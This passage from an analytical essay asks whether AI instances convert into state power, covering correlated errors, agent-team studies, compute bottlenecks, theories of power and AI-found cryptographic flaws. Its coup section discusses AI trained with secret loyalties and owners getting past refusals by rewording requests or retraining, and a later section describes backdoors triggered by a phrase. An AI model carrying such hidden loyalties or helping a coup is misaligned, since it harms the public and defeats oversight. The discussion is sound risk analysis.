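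*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) showed that these scores exaggerate the problem. Two answers to the same question can express different ideas and still look similar because they share a topic and a format. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study passed that threshold two to three times as often, so the scores still reflect some real repetition. Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time, and 80.5% of them compared it to a river. Neither paper measured how much people repeat one another.

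Similar outputs are sometimes desirable. If 1,000 instances read the same delivery note, they should all report the same quantity. And most of the government's analysts would each have different companies to investigate, so they wouldn't be voting on the same question.

Shared errors would still distort the national total. Suppose the model estimates the stocks of 1,000 companies of similar size, and each estimate is typically off by 20%. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically off by about 0.6%. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.3, the total is typically off by about 11%. A model that tends to accept stock figures that are too high will overstate the country's supply, however many companies it covers.

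Shared mistakes are easier to find and fix, which partly makes up for this. A mistake that every instance makes will show up in a small random sample of their work, and one change to the briefing may correct it in all of them. People who each had a different misconception would need separate corrections.

### Adding variety

The holder can also make instances differ on purpose. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more diverse. The ministry could tell one instance to look for reasons why a hospital's estimate is too high and another for reasons why it is too low. Training them differently, for example with separate add-ons, might change their habits more deeply. The economist Phil Trammell thinks that AI teams could eventually be more diverse than human teams because developers can alter neural networks much more than anyone can alter a brain.

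More varied answers don't necessarily have less correlated errors. If every instance reads the same false stock figure, different instructions may produce varied, well-argued memos that all contain it. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proves a related result. If each agent's private material adds nothing to what all of them already have, discussion cannot add information about the answer. It can only help them make better use of what they have. For the hospital's estimate, the ministry should therefore have one instance read the hospital's own report and another read only its suppliers' delivery records.

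### Teams of agents

A team might do better than separate instances if its members can divide a job and combine the results. Kim, Gu and colleagues tested this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) with 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, gave teams and single agents the same total number of steps, and limited teams to four agents.

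| Type of task | Single agent's average score | Change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Common office work | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score, so the best team in financial analysis scored 63.1%. In that task, one agent could study regulation and news, another could read company filings and a third could look at operations, while a coordinator combined their findings. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depended on the one before. When a team built a stone wall, only the third agent did necessary work. The first looked up the recipe and the second checked the supplies, but a single agent spent no time on either step.

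Across six types of task, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average, though the results varied enormously. Teams tended to add little once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. That threshold comes from a statistical model that explained only 37% of the variation in new cases, so the exact number isn't very informative. But the pattern suggests that better models could reduce the need for teams.

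Earlier reports of large gains from teamwork often came from an unfair comparison. Five agents that debate for two rounds produce ten answers, but researchers have often compared them with a model that answers once. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's analysis of results by Choi and colleagues, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, and a debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time. A simple vote among the five agents before they debated was right 74.7% of the time, so the debate made the group less accurate.

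Across nine studies, teams also scored an average of 4.2 percentage points lower than baselines that sampled several answers or had a similar budget. One experiment gave each agent a different part of the evidence, which should favour discussion, but the debating agents did worse than random guessing among the four options. That experiment used a single open-weight model, and stronger models may well be better at sharing information.

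In *At Equal Inference Cost* (2026), a team of agents with separate roles used two to three times as much computing as a single agent and reached the same score of 0.739.

The cost of discussion also grows quickly with the size of the team. Suppose K agents hold T rounds, and in each round after the first, every agent reads everyone else's latest message. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's accounting, the discussion uses as many tokens as

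KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)q

separate answers, where q is the answer's share of the tokens in one attempt. If q is one half, two rounds among five agents cost as much as 20 separate answers. Among 100 agents, they cost as much as 5,150, and among 10,000 agents as much as 50 million.

Nobody would organise 10,000 analysts like that. If every ten analysts report to a coordinator, every ten coordinators report to another, and so on, the hierarchy needs 1,111 coordinators, or about 11% more agents. But findings then pass through four rounds of summary, and each round can lose important details. An ordinary database would often do better. If every analyst records the supplier and delivery date in the same format, a simple query can find the three hospitals waiting for the same shipment.

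There is little direct evidence about teams anywhere near this large. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) tested agents building web applications and found that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose after that. The best team size for quality could be quite different from the one that uses the fewest tokens per agent.

### How much research can happen at once

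The largest claims for premise 6 concern AI research itself, such as Aschenbrenner's claim of a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) explains why research may not speed up in proportion to the number of researchers.

Doubling everything that goes into a bakery will at least double the bread, because the second bakery can do exactly what the first one does. But if a research team doubles and both halves discover the same algorithm, the second discovery is worth almost nothing. More researchers speed up progress only if someone can give them different useful tasks, let them work at the same time and combine what they find.

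Trammell calls the tools for using many researchers in parallel "parallelisation technology". Examples include simulators that let engineers test many factory designs at once and software for managing teams of agents. In his model, the amount of effective research depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or this technology. He thinks researchers have usually been scarcer. AI could reverse this by increasing their number very quickly.

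The pace of progress after AI takes over research then depends on how fast parallelisation technology improves. If it keeps up with the supply of research effort, progress can accelerate as much as conventional models predict. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates without limit, but takes longer to do so. If it improves only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, AI may raise the growth rate only once.

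Trammell also gives a reason for optimism that applies well beyond research, which is that new instances may be much easier to coordinate than people. They can start with identical weights and context, and they can share code and experiment logs without years of education. He expects this to allow a large one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work together, though there would still be a limit. Identical weights also make the instances' errors more alike. In his example, a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

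He doesn't estimate the limit, but he suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time to see when additional agents mostly duplicate each other's work. Until someone runs that experiment at scale, his three cases are more useful for identifying the assumptions a forecast needs than for making a forecast.

### More thinking, the same computing power

Researchers also need something to work with. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research group Forethought, examines this for AI research with a standard formula from economics:

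Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here Y is the speed of progress in AI software, L is the amount of cognitive labour and K is the compute for experiments. α sets the relative weight of labour and compute, and Forethought sets it to one half. ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. When ρ is negative, labour and compute complement each other, so a shortage of compute limits progress even with an unlimited number of researchers.

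If K stays at 1 and ρ is −0.2, L^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero as L grows, and Y approaches 0.5^(−5), or 32. Progress can therefore never become more than 32 times faster, however many researchers join. This limit is very sensitive to ρ, but the effect of the first thousandfold increase in labour is less sensitive.

| ρ | Speed-up from 1,000 times as much labour | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 2 |
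| −0.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 10.4 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 17.6 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 31.6 | No limit |

Making a decade of progress in a year requires a tenfold speed-up. If the substitution parameter between labour and compute is −0.2, that speed-up takes almost a thousand times as much labour. If the parameter is −0.4, a value that Epoch AI took from a study of American manufacturing, the speed-up is impossible without more compute.

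Forethought considers values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 most likely for AI research. Economists usually estimate ρ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, so applying their estimates to a thousandfold change is a large extrapolation. Better algorithms also let researchers run more experiments on the same chips, so the supply of experiments isn't really fixed. These are good reasons to distrust the manufacturing figure, but they don't establish a better one. Forethought's preferred range rests largely on judgements about how much faster AI research could plausibly go.

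The estimates also cover the effect of adding workers, not of improving them. Forethought cites an informal survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that making every researcher as good as the best would speed up progress sixfold. Holders of AI can hope for a similar gain, because instances can be improved as well as copied. For example, Fable 5.2 completes more than twice as many freelance projects acceptably as Fable 5 did. Running extra instances of Fable 5 would have helped only with projects it sometimes got right, and only if somebody could tell which attempts were good.

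This is a strong reply to anyone who expects AI research to stall because too many of the researchers are identical. It supports premise 6 less strongly, since the improvement comes from replacing the model. A government with a month to solve its chemicals problem can't count on a better model arriving in time.

### Where more analysts would help

Most of the chemicals job consists of separate cases, so it is better suited to many instances than most work is. The benefit still varies a lot between parts of the job.

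| Part of the job | Benefit from more instances | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the records of different companies | Nearly proportional | The number of companies and access to their records |
| Searching catalogues for possible substitutes | Large at first | Duplicate finds, then laboratory tests |
| Rechecking a reading from a delivery note | A few useful repeats | Shared errors, especially with images |
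| Judging whether a hospital's estimate is believable | Small without new evidence | Shared errors and the lack of an answer key |
| Working out who depends on the same shipment | Small once the records are complete | Combining the findings |
| Deciding who gets the remaining stock | Almost none | Officials have to agree on priorities |

Assuming that doubling the instances doubles the output is therefore reasonable for the first row but wrong for the last. The government would get more from assigning 9,900 instances to separate companies and 100 to the shared picture than from having all 10,000 try to write a national plan.

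The organization also has no automatic checker for its memos comparable to Lean, which checks mathematical proofs. Its 50 experts can check 8,000 of the 100,000 memos, or 8%. Doubling the number of analysts would double the number of memos, so the same experts could check only 4%. A second set of instances could catch arithmetic mistakes and missing records, but if they all tended to believe a doubtful stock figure, their unanimous approval would be weak evidence that it was correct.

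Another limit is the time taken by steps that extra analysts can't speed up. Suppose writing the briefing, waiting for companies to reply and agreeing on the conclusions take ten days of the month, and the analysts' work takes the other 20. Doubling the number of analysts would cut the total from 30 days to 20, and five times as many would cut it to 14. If waiting for replies takes six of the ten fixed days, the ministry could save most of those six by sending out its questions on the first morning, while still writing the briefing.

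## From movable cognition to power

Even if the chemicals survey shows the government which factories can use substitutes and which hospitals will run out first, the foreign ban is still in place. Political scientists usually define power as getting somebody to do what they otherwise would not, such as lifting that ban. Memos to the government's own officials don't give it that power.

The survey does make the government harder to coerce. Baldwin treats costs as one dimension of power, because a country that can't make another obey may still be able to harm it for refusing. If the foreign power wants a concession in return for its chemicals, every substitute the analysts find reduces what the government would lose by refusing. The same 10,000 instances may therefore add a lot to the government's power to resist but very little to its power to compel.

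### Baldwin and Art on power resources

Baldwin argues that a claim about power means little unless it specifies at least scope (what behaviour changes) and domain (whose behaviour changes). Japan may have more influence over economic issues than military ones, and North Korea the reverse. A resource can also become a liability. In one of Baldwin's examples, a candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened voters with nuclear attack would be certain to lose.

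In *Inter-nation influence revisited*, Baldwin measures the amount of power by how far one country changes the probability that another complies. By this measure, a country that raises the probability from 10% to 90% but is still refused has exercised more power than one that raises it from 80% to 90% and gets its way, so counting only successes would rank the two in the wrong order.

Economists avoid most of this trouble because money is both a means of exchange and a common scale of value. Guzzini (2010), in *Power analysis*, credits the French theorist Raymond Aron with the point that politics has no such scale. Nobody can say how many trade surpluses an alliance is worth, and even nuclear weapons may not help change another country's monetary policy.

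Art (1996), in *American foreign policy and the fungibility of force*, argued that military force can influence many non-military matters. It can do so through spill-over, because trade and investment depend on the peace that armies keep. Another way is linkage, in which a country that protects an ally asks for something unrelated in return, such as a better trade deal. Art also suggested that power is more fungible for strong states than for weak ones. Baldwin, replying in *Force, fungibility, and influence* (1999), objected to this last point with the argument given earlier about the rich person's dollar.

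Art replied in the same journal with *Force and fungibility reconsidered* (1999). According to Guzzini, Art insisted that leaders can sometimes roughly judge each other's capabilities, even if nobody can measure them cleanly. Guzzini answers that such estimates work only as long as the leaders agree on them, so they are a convention that any leader can challenge. He also warns that if every case needs its own account of who is influencing whom, as in Baldwin's approach, the analyst may be unable to predict anything. Baldwin argues that the categories can be broad, and that it is easier to judge whether an architect has enough materials after learning whether the plan is for a birdhouse or a cathedral.

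Both of them could be partly right, since linkage can be real but weak. In *Military Primacy Doesn't Pay (Nearly As Much As You Think)*, Drezner (2013) reviewed the evidence on whether military dominance brings economic gains. He found little sign that it attracts private capital beyond a certain point. Other states did favour their protector economically, but only when there were two rival superpowers. The best evidence was that a dominant power helps keep trade open and reduce conflict, though even those benefits seemed to depend on economic dominance too. In a later exchange, Maass and Norrlof replied that military primacy brings clear benefits, including foreign investment, the global reserve currency and bargaining leverage.

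### What would count as evidence about AI

For Baldwin, a fair test would hold the quantity of AI constant, say 10,000 instances for a month, move it between purposes, and measure whose behaviour changed each time and by how much. The judgements below are guesses, but they show how unevenly the same capacity might perform.

| Target | Desired change | Likely contribution of 10,000 instances |
|---|---|---|
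| Foreign exporter | Lift the ban | Modest: substitutes make the ban less effective |
| Domestic chemical companies | Reveal their stocks | Small: legal powers and trust matter more |
| Foreign spies | Stop breaking into government networks | Possibly large: better defences raise the cost |
| The government's own parliament | Pass an emergency budget | Uncertain: good forecasts help, but mass lobbying by machines could backfire |

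If Art is right, an AI's effects may appear in areas where it isn't working. Suppose a country keeps every instance on cyber defence and protects an ally's power grid. If the ally then accepts a trade deal it would otherwise have rejected, the AI has produced economic power without changing tasks. So a narrow specialist could be quite fungible in bargaining, while a model that does everything could be useless there if nobody depends on it. The evidence would have to show that the ally accepted the deal because of the protection, rather than because the deal was attractive anyway.

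If Drezner's finding carries over, such linkage may work better when two blocs compete to supply AI and their allies can't easily switch. But it may well not carry over, because an ally can probably replace a rented model faster than it can replace an army.

Either test needs the target and the desired behaviour stated in advance. After the United States lost in Vietnam, some scholars explained the loss by saying that it had the power but lacked the will to use it. Guzzini objects that this kind of explanation fits any result. People could make the same excuse for a leading AI holder that failed to get its way, so a forecast that AI will give somebody "power" is of little use without a named target.

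### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. The companies said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They did not name any algorithm or describe a method.

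Anthropic had reported a milder result in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. They also found a new attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use at the time.

This is good evidence that ability in one field can carry over into a strategically important one. Modern cryptography relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, so a model that is good at mathematics is likely to be useful for finding weaknesses. The December findings also concern cryptography that people rely on now. The companies didn't say how much their researchers contributed or whether the models had extra training, so we can't tell how much effort the switch took.

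It also involved some influence, since Baldwin counts providing information as a means of power and the companies' reports led the US government to act. On 2 December, three federal bodies announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that the National Security Agency, in a separate notice, called them "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", while the three bodies found no immediate and widespread threat in their joint notice. The government wants organisations to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics and is designed to withstand quantum computers.

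By Baldwin's measure, though, the companies may have had little influence. They gave officials a reason to hurry, but officials already had post-quantum standards and wanted people to adopt them. The government also influenced the companies, which consulted it on what to disclose and when.

None of the public announcements shows political or military control. Evidence of such control would be a rival changing its plans because somebody had read its messages, or a government making a concession to keep the weaknesses secret. Secret use is possible, and outsiders might not learn of it for decades. But reading messages is only one step toward control. Bletchley Park's decrypts helped the British navy find submarines, but the navy still needed ships and aircraft to attack them.

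The Rupture Brief warns that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult. Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that the companies are restricting access to the research. That gives a few people an advantage, but probably a temporary one, because it shrinks as organisations replace the affected systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing theirs in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now. Other organisations may take much longer, so the slowest could stay exposed for years.

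### Orders that nobody has to accept

A leader who wants 10,000 people to do something new has to persuade, pay or frighten them, and some will refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. An owner can redirect 10,000 AI instances with one instruction. This is useful in a chemicals emergency, but dangerous if the owner wants to do something people would refuse to help with.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove an important check on power. Anyone seizing a country has always needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers and officials. In August 1991, for example, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. If AI can do enough of these people's work, a small group may no longer need so many of them. The paper's main concerns are AI systems that are loyal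 to one leader, systems trained to have secret loyalties, and a few people having exclusive access to the most powerful models.

A simple calculation shows why numbers matter. If each participant in a plot independently has a 1% chance of exposing it, the plot stays secret with probability

0.99^n,

where n is the number of participants. With ten people, that is about 90%. With 1,000, it is about 0.004%, or one chance in 23,000. Real plotters choose loyal people and keep most of them ignorant of the plan, so their chances are better than that, but replacing 990 people with software would still make a plot much easier to hide.

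Models can refuse too, but a model's refusal is a weaker barrier than a person's. Developers train models to turn down harmful requests, and Davidson and his co-authors want that training to cover help with coups. But instances of the same model tend to refuse the same things, so the owner can learn from one session how the others are likely to respond. The owner can then delete the session, reword the request or retrain the model. Retraining can weaken refusals even by accident, as it did in some Llama models. Customers who rent a closed model can't retrain it as freely, so refusals restrain them more than they restrain developers.

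Another objection is that the owner still needs people for physical work. Technicians maintain the data centres, power companies supply them, and soldiers or police would have to occupy buildings until robots could. The weights, chips and contracts may also belong to different companies, any of which could pull out. And the need for human cooperation was never a very reliable check on power, since many coups have succeeded.

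The public also has to accept the result. Guzzini (2009) observes in *On the measure of power and the power of measure* that the most powerful police force is one that doesn't need to shoot, because people recognise its authority. An owner with a million obedient instances would still have to govern people who might strike, refuse to pay taxes or ignore orders. AI surveillance could make resistance riskier, which is a reason not to rely too much on resistance as a check on the owner's power.

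The coup argument is therefore weaker for holding territory than for planning, surveillance and administration, which are desk work that AI can do and where insiders have often raised the alarm. Requiring several people to approve sensitive uses, and letting outsiders inspect the logs, would restore part of the check those insiders provided, but would also make the AI slower to redirect in an emergency.

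### One fault in every copy

Using the same model everywhere also concentrates risk. Suppose each of 10,000 human analysts independently has a 1% chance of secretly working for a foreign power. On average, 100 of them will be disloyal, and the number will almost certainly fall between 60 and 140. Now suppose 10,000 copies of one model do the same work, and there is a 1% chance that somebody hid a harmful instruction in the model's training. On average, 100 copies are still compromised, but there is a 99% chance that none are and a 1% chance that all 10,000 are.

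A ministry might easily survive the first situation, because it can have staff check one another's work and let only a few of them see the most sensitive records. In the second, the instances doing the checking share the flaw of those they check, just as they share ordinary mistakes. A mathematical flaw in a cryptographic algorithm similarly affects every organisation that uses it, however careful its staff are.

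As with shared mistakes, one fix can reach every instance, provided the ministry has kept an earlier version or another supplier's model ready, even a slightly worse one. Finding a hidden fault is harder than fixing it, because the faulty instances may behave normally until a particular phrase appears in their input.

Theft is harder to reverse because the owner can't recall a stolen file. A thief who copies a model's weights gets the equivalent of the whole workforce, given enough chips to run it, whereas a spy who recruits a chemist gets only that chemist's help. The owner keeps all its own capacity but loses exclusivity, which may matter little for finding chemical substitutes and a great deal for finding undisclosed weaknesses in a rival's networks.

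### Getting ahead of rivals

Even without theft, rivals can build or rent models of their own. "AI is a flexible resource" is an absolute claim, which can be true of everybody at once. "AI gives its holder more power than its rivals" is a relative claim, and it depends on what the rivals have. If q is the useful work a model does per unit of compute and C is the compute assigned to the job, a rough measure of A's advantage over B is

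(q_A × C_A) / (q_B × C_B).

Suppose A and B have equally good models and A has 1.5 times as much compute, about OpenAI's lead over Anthropic at the end of 2025. A can then do 1.5 times as much work as B. If both double their compute, each can do twice as much work, but the ratio stays at 1.5. If B then releases a model that does twice as much work per unit of compute, the ratio falls to 0.75. This calculation assumes that extra instances keep adding useful work, so it overstates the advantage on jobs that are hard to divide.

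The ratio can also differ from one field to another, because holders choose where to put their compute. Suppose A has 100 units of equally good AI capacity and B has 60, and each spreads them evenly over five fields. A leads by 20 to 12 in every field. If B moves everything into one field, it leads there by 60 to 20 but abandons the other four. A can regain the lead by moving 41 more units there. If that takes an afternoon, B has gained little, but if A must first spend three months replacing specialised chips, B has that long to use its lead.

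Fungibility therefore helps a holder most when its rivals are slow to move. When everyone can redirect models quickly, leads in particular fields should be shorter, and total compute and model quality will matter more. A short lead can still be decisive if it produces something lasting, such as a patent, captured territory or a copy of a rival's secret files. The cryptography case suggests that some leads will be very short, since two companies separately made similar discoveries within months of each other. In their joint statement, the companies added that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research.

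A lead in AI doesn't guarantee that a particular target will comply, either. Guzzini rejects the idea that a state with the most of every resource must be powerful in every relationship, because it can't use its army against friends as it would against enemies. Similarly, a state that leads in AI may be able to break into an ally's computers more easily than an enemy's, but it could lose the ally by doing so.

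In the chemicals emergency, suppose a neighbouring government faces the same ban and rents the same model. If either country finds a safe substitute and shares it, both are better off, so the neighbour's AI helps. But if only 500 tonnes of the original chemical remain on the market and each country needs all of it, 10,000 analysts on both sides won't increase the supply. Both countries will probably find the seller on the first day, and the one with more money, better relations or a faster ship will get the chemical.
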